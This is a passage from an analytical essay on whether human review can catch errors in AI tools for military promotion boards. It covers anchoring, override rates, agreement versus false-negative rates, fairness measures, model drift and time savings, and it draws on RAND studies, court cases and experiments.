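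Green would require an agency to first justify using the software for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of review works. The public or its representatives could then examine the case and reject it. Green doesn't propose removing the colonel, but Collins, starting from similar evidence, would remove the reviewer. They differ partly because Collins is discussing an AI whose accuracy researchers had measured against right answers, while Green is worried about official systems that nobody has tested so well.

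One reply to Green is that reviewers do catch serious mistakes. Army staff restored the intelligence officers whom AutoCSL had left out, and specialists in the Home Office pilot removed defective summaries. But the Army's career managers could compare whole lists, and the Home Office specialists' only job was to check the output. Neither group was approving recommendations one at a time. Both examples fit Green's view that an organisation should show that its review method suits the errors it expects.

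Another reply is that people with AI do better than people alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues found. A reviewed system may therefore be better than an unaided board even if the reviewers miss a lot. This is a fair argument for using software, but it doesn't show that people will correct a poor system, because the improvement may come entirely from the software's advice.

Supporters of oversight also want a person involved for reasons other than catching errors. Wilson and colleagues mention that a person can allow for local circumstances, be held accountable, and give reasons that others can challenge. An officer might value these things even from a reviewer who rarely changes a result. But a colonel who hasn't read the file can't provide them, so this argument supports a much more demanding review than a signature.

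Finally, Green's institutional reviewers would be people too. An agency that has spent years and a large budget on a system has a strong incentive to approve it, and its test report could become as much of a formality as the colonel's signature. But institutional reviewers have the clear advantage that they can examine thousands of cases together, and the biases in the Washington and Danish studies are visible only at that scale.

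### Making review work

Reviewers can counter anchoring most directly by scoring each file before they see the software's output. The Washington experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, because participants chose both groups about equally in the first round, before they had seen any recommendations. If they had recorded a choice in every round before seeing the AI's advice, they could have seen how much it changed their choices. The medical results also support keeping judgements separate. The Air Force could have members vote first and then reopen only the files on which their average differs from the software's score by at least a set amount. Members might still move towards the software's score in the second vote, but only on those files, and both sets of scores would be on record.

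As with summaries, this order of reading loses the time the software might save. It also rules out using the software to screen out files before the board meets, since board members can't form a first impression of a file they never see.

Planted test cases directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. Staff could add files with recommendations they know are wrong, such as an outstanding record marked "do not select", and count how many each board member challenges. They would also need to add some correct recommendations that look surprising, or a member could pass the test by objecting to everything. If a member caught 12 of 20 wrong recommendations, the measured catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. Pooling all members' results would give a better estimate for the board.

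Planted files are limited because staff can be sure of the right answer only in clear cases. A board might catch every planted file and still do badly near the cut line, where the software's errors are hardest to see. In effect, every case in Dell'Acqua's experiment had a known answer, and the results show how much such cases can reveal about reviewers. The experiment didn't test whether hiding such cases among real files keeps reviewers alert, the other benefit supporters hope for.

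Random audits of rejected files can find mistakes that no reviewer had a chance to catch. They would work better if staff mixed the rejected files with ones that the software had passed. Auditors who know that every file was rejected already know the software's recommendation and may be anchored by it. Staff should also add up the results by branch, job type and background. No recruiter at Jobindex could have noticed the imbalance between men and women from one vacancy, especially without seeing the candidates' sex.

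Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for feedback on outcomes because they said they couldn't judge the AI or themselves without it. But a little feedback may not be enough. Dell'Acqua's recruiters learned the right answer after each practice application but still overrode a perfect system, and their accuracy changed little between the first and second halves of the main task.

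Feedback is much harder to provide in the military, where it would take years to arrive and cover only the officers whom the board selected. It could even mislead the board, because if the software and the board both reject good instructors, board members will see only a list of successful officers and conclude that the selection process is working.

Requiring written reasons can remove some of the incentive to agree with the machine. But if members must give reasons only for overrides, as in the compromise that Kuncel and colleagues suggested, agreeing becomes the quickest option. Requiring reasons for both would even out the work. A useful form might ask for the strongest fact in the file against the decision the member is about to make, because nobody can answer that from the recommendation alone. Members might still copy standard phrases or have a chatbot write their reasons. None of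 the experiments above tested this remedy, so a service should first try it on old files that include known errors.

Warnings are easier to provide, but the evidence on whether they work is mixed. In one experiment on personnel selection, people warned about possible system errors checked more carefully, but reminding people of their own responsibility made no difference. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the warning about discrimination did not stop participants from discriminating. Perhaps a warning to check particular facts is easier to act on than a warning about a bias that people can't see in any one case.

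Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations from the AI nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. They think designers should pay more attention to dividing the work so that people and AI each do the parts they are better at. Only three of the 106 experiments had tried a planned division, and their results were positive on average but too few to be conclusive. For a promotion board, software might check that the record is complete and compare ratings by the same rater, while members judge what an unusual job shows about an officer.

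Dell'Acqua raises the possibility that employers might get better decisions from less accurate AI because it keeps people attentive. The evidence is too weak to justify using less accurate AI for this purpose. The group with the weaker AI was about as accurate as the group with the stronger AI, and both did far worse than the stronger AI would have done alone. A military service could encourage its promotion board to pay more attention without giving it worse advice.

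All these remedies depend on members having enough time and the power to change the result. They also depend on how superiors react. If the managers in the bonus experiment are typical, a service that wants honest review would have to protect members who override the software for good reasons, even when they turn out to be wrong.

### What an override rate can show

Organisations like to quote the override rate, the share of cases in which people overrule the software, because it is easy to count. The Army's generals made just over a dozen substitutions to AutoCSL's first list, which could mean the software was very good or the generals had little basis for disagreeing.

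Suppose software marks each of the 1,041 files in the major's category "select" or "do not select", and members override it 20 times, about 2% of cases. The table compares two invented systems and ignores the fixed number of places to keep the sums simple.

| | Good software | Poor software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 110 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that correct a mistake | 16 | 10 |
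| Overrides that create a mistake | 4 | 10 |
| Mistakes left after review | 13 | 110 |

Both boards override the machine at the same rate, but the first has nearly halved the number of mistakes and the second has not reduced it. To tell the two boards apart, the Air Force would have to know how many mistakes the members missed and how many of their overrides were wrong.

A very low override rate limits how many mistakes members can have corrected. If they made 20 overrides, they corrected at most 20 mistakes. If a separate audit suggests that the software made about 110, then at least about 90 got through. Without the audit, the service can't conclude from a low rate that the software is accurate or that the members are careless.

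High override rates are just as ambiguous. Recruiters with the stronger AI in Dell’Acqua's experiment overrode it in about 26 of every 100 cases. The AI alone would have got 85 right, and the recruiters got about 74. These figures imply that about 8 overrides corrected a mistake and about 18 created one. The recruiters caught half of the AI's mistakes, which sounds like effective oversight, but they added more than twice as many of their own. (The estimate is rough. The same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters caught nearly all its mistakes, which is hard to believe.)

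People also override systems for reasons unrelated to accuracy. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* reports research in which managers ignored AI ratings of their staff when they didn't like the result. In the Joint Research Centre's study, participants overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, the managers who overrode the hiring test most often hired workers who left sooner.

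Changes in the override rate can be more informative than its level, provided the service also knows what else has changed. If overrides fall after a retraining and the catch rate on planted files stays the same, the software has probably improved. If both fall, the members have probably stopped looking. Breaking the rate down by reviewer and by type of case also helps. A member who overrides nothing in several hundred files, including planted ones with obvious errors, isn't reviewing them. A cluster of overrides in one branch may point to a fault in the software, like the one that affected the intelligence officers.

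## How accurate must the system be?

Having people review software's decisions is worthwhile only if they can correct its mistakes without adding too many of their own. A service therefore has to know how often the software is wrong, which means it must first decide what the right answers are.

### Imitating boards and predicting performance

Developers of promotion software usually treat past boards' decisions as the right answers. David Schulker told Federal News Network that RAND wanted a model that could score an officer's record as a human judge would, and he and his colleagues fitted their records tool to the results of past boards. The obvious measure for such a tool is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which its output matches the human judgement. AutoCSL's 96.4% is one such rate. A high agreement rate shows that the software imitates boards well.

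Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later performance. It is easy to confuse with how closely a score agrees with a promotion board, and the Air Force has used the language of one for the other. *Field Test of the Weighted Airman Promotion System* (Koplyay, 1969) describes an early trial of the points formula for enlisted promotions. The planned "validation" was to measure how closely the formula's list agreed with a board's.

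Imitating the promotion boards' past decisions is good enough if the boards chose well. Cabreros and colleagues warn that error rates are useful only if past outcomes are a reasonable "gold standard". They suggest training the software on another measure of who should have been promoted, such as later career performance, if past promotion decisions were poor.

It is hard to tell whether software would choose better than the board, because the Air Force never sees how rejected officers would have performed if promoted. Suppose the software would have replaced 60 of the board's 485 choices with 60 other officers. The Air Force can see how the board's 60 perform. If they do badly, the software was probably right to rate them low, but the Air Force still can't see whether the replacements would have done better.

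Officers promoted at the second attempt provide some evidence of how passed-over officers would have performed. Hoffman and colleagues used a similar comparison in hiring, following applicants whom a manager passed over but the firm hired later. But the officers promoted later have another year's experience, and they include only those whom a second board chose.

Later performance is also partly a matter of opinion. The usual evidence would be an officer's reports as a lieutenant colonel and whether a board picks the officer for colonel. If the service undervalues instructors, it may do so again at the next grade, and software that marked them down will appear to have predicted correctly. Training results are less open to this problem, so it mattered that the text scores in the Officer Training School study helped predict them. But training results cover only a small part of what an officer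 does.

### Would another board choose the same people?

Even if the system only has to imitate a promotion board, its agreement with one board means little until we know how closely two boards would agree with each other. Some of the best descriptions of this problem come from lawsuits by officers who were passed over.

In *Haselrig v. United States*, Judge Horn of the US Court of Federal Claims considered the case of an Air Force major whom three boards had passed over for lieutenant colonel. The Air Force later corrected errors in the major's record and sent it to special selection boards. Each board scored it alongside ten benchmark files from near the original cut line, five selected and five rejected, without knowing which file was in dispute. To succeed, the major's file had to score higher than all five rejected files and at least as high as one of the selected files. Special boards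 turned the major down five times.

Both sides agreed that a special board might rank the benchmark files differently from the original board, so a file the original board had rejected could rank above files it had selected. Horn thought this unsurprising: "Different members of a board will score the same records differently".

Under the rule, such inconsistency hurts the officer's chances. Suppose all eleven files are equally good and the special board's scores put them in random order, with no ties. The disputed file must come ahead of all five rejected files, which would happen about one time in six, so an officer as good as those the original board promoted would usually lose.

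The major also obtained figures showing that special boards promoted only 21% of officers whose records had been corrected to show a "Definitely Promote" recommendation. The regular board in 1990 had promoted 99.8% of on-time candidates with that recommendation. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because officers who reach special boards may have weaker files in other respects. Horn held that the figures alone couldn't show a flaw in the procedure.

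The way a large board divides its work also introduces chance. Wiese's *Order on Plaintiff’s Motion for Reconsideration* describes Air Force boards of the 1980s, whose roughly 40 to 45 members split into panels. Staff assigned files to the panels in blocks of twenty by the last digits of officers' social security numbers, and each panel filled its own share of the places. An officer therefore competed only with others whose files went to the same panel.

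Dividing the files among panels would cause errors even if every panel ranked its files perfectly. If five panels shared the 1,041 files in the major's category and each selected the same proportion, some would by chance get more than their share of the best 485 officers and others fewer. On average, about 13 of the best 485 would lose their places to weaker officers whose files went to other panels.

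Panels may also differ in how generously they score. In the trial that Koplyay analysed, boards in Alaska scored airmen seeking promotion to the fourth enlisted grade. At one base, five-member panels gave an average of 79 on a scale adjusted to 100, while three-member panels gave 64. These panels read different files, and the larger ones scored only 38 airmen, so differences between the airmen may explain part of the gap. In the next two grades, average scores at the trial's two bases were nearly identical.

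#### A rough estimate of the ceiling

The Officer Training School study gives a starting point for estimating how closely two promotion boards would agree. The correlation between one board member's scores and another's was about 0.60. Adding up several members' scores makes the total more stable, and a standard formula shows by how much. For two separate boards of five:

correlation between totals = (5 × 0.60) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.60) = 0.88

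If scores follow a bell curve, two such boards choosing 485 officers from the same 1,041 files would differ on about 80 places. Promotion boards practise together before they score, so their members may agree more closely than this. Even if the correlation between members' scores were 0.80, the two boards would differ on about 50 places.

This limits how closely software can match a board. With a correlation of 0.60 between members, even a program that exactly reproduced the average verdict of thousands of boards would differ from any single board on nearly 60 of the 485 places. Each board's verdict is partly chance, so some of the software's apparent errors are really the board's.

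The Air Force could measure how much boards normally disagree, rather than rely on these estimates, by having a second board independently score a few hundred of the same files. Without that comparison, it can't tell whether a 90% match is excellent or poor.

### Forty missing officers

As in the special operations test, software can agree with a board on most candidates and still wrongly exclude many. In a hypothetical case, a board would invite 400 of 1,200 candidates to the next stage. The software also invites 400, 360 of them the same people. The two agree on about 93% of all candidates, but the software excludes 40 people the board would have invited.

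| | Software invites | Software rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board would invite | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Board would reject | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |

The software's decision matches the board's for 360 + 760 = 1,120 officers, or 93.3%. But the software rejects 40 of the 400 officers whom the board would have invited, a false negative rate of 10%. Most of the matches are the 760 rejections, many of which may have been easy decisions.

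The agreement rate becomes more misleading as the number of places falls. If the board chose 12 officers out of 1,200 and the software chose 12 others, they would still agree about 1,176 officers, or 98%.

Correlations can mislead in the same way. In Alaska, Koplyay ranked 371 airmen competing for the seventh enlisted grade, first by the points formula alone and then by the formula plus a board's score. The two sets of totals correlated at 0.98, and Koplyay concluded that the board score had little or no effect on the rankings. But there were 46 promotions to give, and only 40 airmen made the top 46 on both lists. The two lists therefore gave the same result for about 97% of the airmen, but six of the 46 promotions, or 13%, depended on which list the Air Force used.

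Whether 40 missing officers is too many depends partly on how many of the first board's 400 a second human board would have dropped. If it would have dropped 60, the software's 40 would be hard to call a failure, but if it would have dropped only ten, the software has added a lot of error.

### Why errors gather near the cut line

A small scoring error changes the result only for a file close to the cut line. Suppose the line is at 8.0 and the software's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The table shows the chance that an error puts a file on the wrong side of the line.

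| True distance from the cut line | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 37% |
| 0.3 points | 16% |
| 0.6 points | 2% |
| 1.0 points | 0.04% |

Many files are close to the line because scores bunch together. In the Alaska trial, 850 airmen competed for 212 promotions to the fifth grade, and 66 airmen had the same board score at the cut. The Air Force promoted 29 of the 66. It broke such ties with points for seniority, performance ratings and medals. Koplyay saw a problem with having a board look at tied files again. If a second look could separate the files, either the first look had been wrong or the second relied on something the airmen couldn't see.

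Accuracy across the whole pool is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the cases that need judgement. In the example of 1,200 files, suppose that 300 are near the line and account for 76 of the 80 disagreements. The software then agrees with the board on 99.6% of the other 900 files but only 75% of those 300. The service should publish both figures, since a reader who sees only the overall 93.3% might reasonably assume that it applies to our major.

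Some mistakes are also more serious than others. If 36 of the 40 missing officers would have ranked near the bottom of the board's list, another board might have left them out too, and the service loses little by promoting others instead. The remaining four might have been among the board's strongest choices. Random scoring error would almost never remove such strong candidates, so the likely cause is something the software can't read, such as an unusual job or a branch with a different writing style. Investigators should start with those four files. The missing military intelligence officers were probably left out because of this kind of error, and even the most careful review of files near the cut line would not have found them all.

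### When human review pays

Near the cut line, software makes more mistakes for people to correct, but people are also more likely to overturn a sound decision. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on five quantities:

- p, the share of the software's decisions that are wrong
- q, the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers correct
- r, the share of right decisions that reviewers wrongly override
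- L, the cost of a wrong decision
- c, the cost of reviewing one case

On average, a review saves pqL by correcting mistakes and loses (1 − p)rL by creating new ones. It pays when

pqL − (1 − p)rL > c

Suppose the software is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers catch half its mistakes, a wrong decision costs $50,000, and a review costs $40 (twenty minutes at $120 an hour). All these numbers are invented. The table compares two groups of reviewers over 10,000 cases.

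| | Wrongly override 0.3% | Wrongly override 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Software's mistakes | 100 | 100 |
| Mistakes corrected | 50 | 50 |
| New mistakes | 30 | 59 |
| Mistakes after review | 80 | 109 |
| Gain per case, before paying for the review | $101.50 | −$47.00 |
| Gain per case, after paying for it | $61.50 | −$87.00 |

The second group does harm even if it is unpaid. Reviewers break even if they wrongly override about 0.42% of sound decisions, or one in 236. That standard is hard to meet for a board that judges files near the cutoff inconsistently.

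Reviewers must meet a stricter standard when the software is more accurate. If the software were wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewers could wrongly override about 5.5% of its sound decisions, or one in 18, before they added more errors than they corrected. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did not meet even a looser standard. They caught about half the mistakes of the stronger AI, which was wrong 15% of the time, so to avoid adding more errors than they corrected, they could override no more than about 9% of its right answers. By the rough estimate given earlier, they overrode about 21%.

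A decision's importance does not by itself justify human review, though people often argue that some decisions are too important to leave to a machine. A more important decision has a higher L, which increases the benefit of each corrected mistake and the harm of each new one by the same proportion. A higher L can justify spending more on a review that removes more mistakes than it adds, but it makes a review that adds more than it removes even worse.

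The calculation changes if the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Suppose staff review only the officers whom the software rejected, and that restoring an officer who deserved a place gains $50,000, while restoring one who didn't costs $10,000. If reviewers wrongly override 0.6% of sound rejections, they now gain an average of $250 and lose about $59 per case, well worth the review's $40 cost. The lower figure for a wrong restoration is plausible where places are limited, because the officer who loses a place is usually near the cut line and only slightly better than the one who takes it.

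Clerical checks are an even better case for review, because a checker can usually tell for certain whether a form is wrong. Air Force Reserve Command requires checks on only a tenth of promotion recommendation forms, but its personnel centre checks all of them and caught more than 350 errors in one year. An uncaught error can lead to a special selection board, which can cost nearly $30,000 per panel and take 200 to 280 hours of senior officers' time. If each check cost $40, checking would pay for itself by preventing one board in every 750 forms, even without counting the officers' time. Multiplying the 350 errors by $30,000 would exaggerate the saving, because not all of them would have led to a board.

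A service can measure q and r separately only if it knows the right answer, so the problem of planted files arises again. It can estimate both well in clear cases. In cases near the cutoff, even p is uncertain, and averaging several independent scores may help more than asking one reviewer to approve or reject the software's score.

### RAND's safety test and gradual rollout

The accuracy a system needs depends on its use, since missing an item in a summary is less serious than dropping an officer from the pool. Schulker and colleagues, advising the Air Force, call a system safe if it is accurate, fair and explainable, and recommend publishing acceptable limits on each for different classes of use. They expect this to encourage adoption, presumably because developers would know in advance what a system had to achieve.

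Publishing limits in advance also makes it harder for officials to lower the standard after disappointing results. The agreement rate wouldn't be a suitable measure for either software that highlights lines in a file or a screen. The Air Force might instead require that the highlighting software miss no more than 5% of the items that experienced officers consider important. It might require that a screen reject no more than 1% of the officers whom a board would choose, both overall and in every branch. Both figures are invented for illustration.

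RAND's *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management* turns the test into a framework for measuring and improving a system's safety. The researchers tried the framework on systems they built for officer promotion boards and for the boards that choose officers for further education.

The three requirements can conflict. *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management* (Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about ethical principles for software in general, and adds that an organisation may favour some principles because they are easier to measure. Accuracy, unlike explanation, has an obvious numerical measure. An officer might prefer a slightly less accurate score that comes with reasons, because the officer can challenge a wrong reason.

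Gelder and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, also recommend comparing the software with current practice. This is a fairer standard than perfection, provided the service measures its boards as carefully as its software, but boards have never had to publish their false negative rates.

RAND advises raising either the stakes or the software's influence gradually, and the Air Force could do this in two ways. In promotion, where the stakes are already high, it might start with summaries, then show board members a software score after they have voted, and only later consider recommendations. Or it could let software screen applicants for a short course, where a mistake delays someone by a few months, and move on to more important selections if that went well. Raising only one at a time gives staff a better idea of the cause if mistakes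 increase.

A service can learn the most about the software's accuracy before the software influences any decisions. It can run the software without showing the board the results while the board reads every file, then count how many of the board's choices the software would have rejected. Once the software starts screening, the board no longer reads the rejected files, so the service can get this evidence only from random audits. The service should therefore finish most of its testing before it uses the software to save time.

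One silent trial may not be enough. If a board chooses 400 officers and the software would have rejected none of them, the true rate of wrongful exclusion could still be as high as about 0.75%, with 95% confidence, which is within the hypothetical limit of 1%. But if the board chose only 20 officers from a small branch and the software rejected none, the true rate for that branch could be as high as 14%. The service would need to run trials for several years or have people read all the files from small branches.

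### Error rates for different groups

An acceptable overall error rate can also hide a bad one for some group. Suppose the 1,200 candidates in the invented example include 900 from Group A and 300 from Group B, and the board would invite a third of each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 900 | 300 |
| Board would invite | 300 (33.3%) | 100 (33.3%) |
| Software invites | 315 (35.0%) | 85 (28.3%) |
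| Wrongly excluded by software | 20 | 20 |
| False negative rate | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Agreement rate | 93.9% | 91.7% |

The agreement rates are close, but a deserving officer in Group B is three times as likely to lose an invitation. The software would still pass a common check, the "four-fifths rule", which US employment regulators use to flag possible discrimination. Under this rule, the lowest group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, and here it is 81%.

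Cabreros and colleagues describe several mathematical definitions of fairness and match three of them to the Defense Department's aims. "Fairness through unawareness", which means removing race, sex and similar items from the data, is closest to the aim of avoiding discrimination. An equal false negative rate is closest to promotion on merit, because deserving officers in every group are then equally likely to be wrongly excluded. "Statistical parity", or equal selection rates, is closest to the aim of a representative force.

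Removing a characteristic often doesn't remove its influence, as with the branch labels that AutoCSL ignored. Cabreros and colleagues recall a résumé-scoring system at Amazon that marked down phrases such as "women's rugby team", although it was not given the applicants' sex. Board members and staff generally told researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses that removing such information from a board's files would have no significant effect on results, and some thought it would make the files harder to understand. These are opinions, though, and people are not always aware of what influences them.

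#### Why the measures conflict

A group's selection rate depends on b, the share of the group who deserve selection; t, the share of deserving officers whom the software selects; and f, the share of other officers whom it selects by mistake.

selection rate = b × t + (1 − b) × f

Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of audits, that half of one group and 30% of another deserve selection. If the software selects 90% of the deserving officers and 10% of the others in each group, it will select 50% of the first group and 34% of the second. To make these selection rates equal, it would have to make more mistakes of some kind in one of the groups. Software with equal error rates across groups can have equal selection rates only if the groups have the same share of deserving officers, or if it selects deserving and undeserving officers at the same rate, in which case it can't tell them apart. The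 same arithmetic applies to human boards.

Cabreros and colleagues tried several corrections on simulated promotion data. When they removed race, the software still selected the advantaged group more often, and it became less accurate. When they instead transformed the data so that none of the other items was correlated with race, selection rates became equal and accuracy fell slightly, but the advantaged group then had the higher false negative rate. Another method, designed to equalise overall error rates, seemed to widen the gap in selection rates. Because the data were simulated, the sizes of these effects don't matter much, but the results show that a correction can improve one measure while making another worse.

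Fairness measures also need to be paired with an accuracy requirement. Software that recommended every candidate would have equal selection and error rates for all groups, but it would be useless to a board with 485 places to fill.

The most direct way to help Group B would be a lower cut line for its officers. But this treats officers differently because of their group, and Cabreros and colleagues note that people may see it as explicit discrimination. Finding out why the software misses Group B's officers is usually better. If those officers tend to serve in jobs that the software scores inaccurately, retraining it on those jobs would correct the error for everyone who holds them.

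An equal false negative rate also relies on past boards to identify who deserved promotion. If those boards held one group to a higher standard, software could match their decisions equally well in every group and still preserve that standard. Cabreros and colleagues cite 2014 research which found that Air Force promotion decisions did not differ by race or sex among officers with similar records. That is reassuring about the boards, but the reports that make up the records could still be biased.

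### When forms and wording change

A system that passes all these tests can get worse without anyone altering it. Gelder and colleagues warn that models trained on historical data can lose predictive power over time, a problem usually called drift.

Wording is one cause, because raters can learn to add a favoured phrase to any officer's file. Suppose that "Joint Staff next" at first appears in the files of 30% of the officers whom boards promote and 5% of those they pass over, and that a few years later the figures are 90% and 80%. The phrase then barely helps to predict who will be promoted, but the software gives it the same large weight until somebody refits the model.

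Evaluation forms also change, sometimes within one career. The major in the Haselrig case had "Officer Effectiveness Reports" from the 1970s and 1980s and "Officer Performance Reports" from later years. If a new form lowers every file's score by 0.3 points, the order of merit stays the same, but a screen with a fixed cut line would reject many more people. The ranking does change during a transition if some commands adopt the new form before others. Their officers drop 0.3 points relative to everyone else, which can decide the career of an officer near the line.

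Sometimes the service's needs change while the files stay the same. If a Secretary told boards to give more weight to technical skill, the members could do so the next day. Software trained on ten years of earlier boards' decisions would keep favouring the officers those boards preferred. Its developers would most likely quote its agreement with those decisions, which would be just as high as before.

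Hyde and colleagues report that the 2025 version of RAND's records tool adapts more readily to changes in the data, and they advise the Air Force to keep both its text and its database records up to date. Adapting quickly is risky if the new data come from boards that have already seen the software's scores, because the model would then be trained partly on decisions its own scores may have influenced. Each year, some files should therefore go to members who haven't seen any software output, to provide fresh evidence for testing and retraining.

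Gelder and colleagues also suggest monitoring a model with test cases whose correct classifications are known. These would show whether an update had broken something. They wouldn't reveal a change in how raters write unless staff kept adding recent files, because the software would still correctly score the old phrases in the old files.

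## Does automation reduce the work?

Auditing and retraining a system take people's time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for automating. Supporters make two claims. One is that software will cut the total hours a service spends choosing people, and the other is that those hours will go to harder cases. Malejko made the second claim about the Army's enlisted boards in Task & Purpose, saying that screening could help members "focus their valuable time and resources" on the most competitive soldiers. A service can't fully achieve both, because hours moved to harder cases still count toward the total.

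### How long boards spend on a file

In 2017 the Army was running about 90 centralised boards a year, according to the U.S. Army's *HRC addresses Board File preparation in Facebook outreach to field*. According to Pons's *How well do you understand the AF enlisted evaluation board process?*, Air Force enlisted boards considered more than 35,000 records a year, in panels of three that sat for two to four weeks depending on the grade. If each of the three panel members spent two minutes on every record, the reading would take 3,500 hours a year.

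Army command boards went faster than that. Army Times' *How the Army picks battalion commanders could get a major overhaul* (2019) reported that 25 senior leaders spent just over a minute on each of nearly 1,000 candidates. *Reinventing the Leader Selection Process* (Spain, 2020) reports about 90 seconds for each of some 1,900 officers, which comes to about 48 hours of reading per member. Army boards met at Fort Knox for three weeks, or about 120 working hours, according to Federal News Network. If these figures describe similar boards, members spent well under half their time on the first reading. Software that removed 40% of the files would then save about 19 of the 120 hours, or 16%, unless the board's other work shrank too.

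*Dazed and Confused* (McNeil, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a Marine Corps board that considered 737 officers for colonel in six days. Eight voting members did most of the work. McNeil, a Marine personnel officer, assumes ten-hour days without breaks and calculates that the board had 4.9 minutes per officer. It would have had about 12 minutes per officer if it had spent all its time on the 293 who were in the zone, and a single record can exceed 180 pages.

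These times are for the whole board sitting together, so they are consistent with the twenty minutes that one Marine reader had for each file. Each of the eight members had about 92 files to prepare. At twenty minutes per file, preparation takes about 31 of the 60 hours and leaves 29 hours for 737 briefings, or about 2.4 minutes per officer. The members' combined time was 480 hours, or about 39 minutes per officer.

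McNeil wants software to chart each officer's marks and flag the unusual ones before the board meets, but doesn't want an algorithm to decide. McNeil also asks for more board members or longer sessions.

### What a screen saves

Suppose a board has 3,000 files and five members, and each member spends two minutes on each file. The reading takes 500 hours. Software then screens out 40% of the files, which would have taken 200 of those hours. The table shows how much of that the service keeps under different checks on the 1,200 excluded files. (All the numbers are invented.)

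| Check on the excluded files | Hours spent checking | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| One person looks at each file for one minute | 20 | 180 |
| All five members review a random tenth in full | 20 | 180 |
| One member reviews every file in full | 40 | 160 |
| All five members review every file in full | 200 | 0 |

The time saved is the number of excluded files multiplied by the reduction in reading time per file. In the second row, that is 1,200 × (10 − 1) minutes, or 180 hours. Full review by everyone adds software to the old process but saves no reading time.

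The options in the second and third rows take the same review time but protect officers differently. A one-minute look gives every excluded officer some human attention, though only a tenth of what the full board would have given. The random sample gives a much better estimate of how often the software is wrong, but no person opens the other 1,080 files. AutoCSL cut the time from weeks to less than 18 hours with an arrangement close to those at the top of the table, since the branches checked the list but no board read the excluded files.

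The board could also keep working for 500 hours and spend the time it saves on the remaining files. After 20 hours of checks, each member would have 3.2 minutes for each of the 1,800 files instead of two. This is what the second claim means in practice. It is an improvement, but nobody can read a 180-page record in 3.2 minutes.

### Where the work comes back

Records must be corrected before people or software can score them. Beery's *Utah Army National Guard Completes Enlisted Promotions with Transparent, Soldier-Driven EPS Board* describes how the Guard considered 676 soldiers for promotion in November 2025. The 147 board members averaged ten minutes per packet and spent more than 2,200 hours in all. The team also validated more than 12,000 lines of data, and records staff updated over 700 civilian degrees, loaded 600 course completions and entered 4,500 awards.

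Software could calculate most of a Utah soldier's score, because 77% of it comes directly from official records, but somebody would still have to enter the 4,500 awards. The data work might even grow, because a board member who knows the job can notice a missing medal, while a program would award no points for it.

Officials tend to look at how many hours a tool saves. For *Modernizing Department of Defense Civilian Human Resources*, Crosby, Thompson and colleagues interviewed officials and technical experts about AI in the Pentagon's civilian personnel work. A key test of a tool was whether it cut the labour spent on tedious tasks such as looking up personnel laws and policies. One official thought a tool for questions about them would "save everyone so much time".

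The same interviews show some of the effort involved. One person described years of regular meetings to clean up data, and another was "not sure if I've seen benefits yet" from certain efforts to join databases. The researchers interviewed only six people, some referred by others, and collected opinions rather than measurements. Still, the interviews point to a problem with measuring savings. If one office cleans the data and another saves the time, the second office's figures will overstate the software's benefit.

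According to MyBaseGuide's *The Air Force is Testing AI for Promotion Boards*, Wolfe argued that AI could reduce the time Air Force personnel staff spend preparing for boards. The team running the experiments has meanwhile grown from 30 people to about 100, although promotion is only one of its projects.

Summaries need checking too, and the time saved depends on who checks them. In the 3,000-file example, suppose a summary halves each member's reading time to one minute, which saves 250 hours. If every member then spends a minute comparing the summary with the file, nothing is saved. If one specialist instead spends two minutes checking each summary before the board sees it, the checks take 100 hours and the net saving is 150 hours, because each check serves all five readers. A Marine board, where one member reads each file and briefs the others, would gain much less from this arrangement.

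Appeals can take more time than any of these checks. One extra special selection board would take at least 200 hours of senior officers' time, which would cancel out the 180 hours the screen saved unless the panel could settle several officers' cases together. But software that found errors in records before the original board met could prevent some appeals and save just as much time.

Retraining and auditing the software take roughly the same number of staff hours however many boards use it. Suppose they take 1,000 hours a year. If the software saves 180 hours per board, a service needs to use it for six boards a year to save time overall. An organisation that runs 90 boards can easily do that, provided one model works for many of them. An analyst's hour also costs less than a general's. But a model trained on captains' evaluations may need separate work before it can handle sergeants' evaluations,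 and a small branch with its own way of writing them may need further work.

### Harder files and busier readers

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem for operators of industrial plants. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who may end up with the hardest parts of the job. The operator must also watch the system for mistakes, although the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. And operators who seldom do the job by hand lose the skill they need when the system fails.

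Much of this applies to a board that sees only the files that pass a screen. The screen removes the easy rejections, and the remaining files are harder to tell apart. If members need three minutes instead of two for each of the 1,800 files, they together spend 450 hours, and the saving falls from 200 hours to 50, not counting any time spent checking excluded files. Members may also lose their sense of the scoring scale. They are supposed to give an average record 7.5, but after ten years of screening, few colonels would have read a full pool.

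Workload affects how well people watch a system. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 40 people use a simple flight simulator with an automatic system that looked for faults and missed some. When participants also had to steer and manage fuel, those whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its misses than those whose system's reliability kept changing. When participants only had to look for faults, they caught the misses very well. The Marine board's work was closer to handling several tasks at once. By McNeil's estimate, a member prepares up to 15 briefings a day while judging 70 to 80 other cases, often with jet lag.

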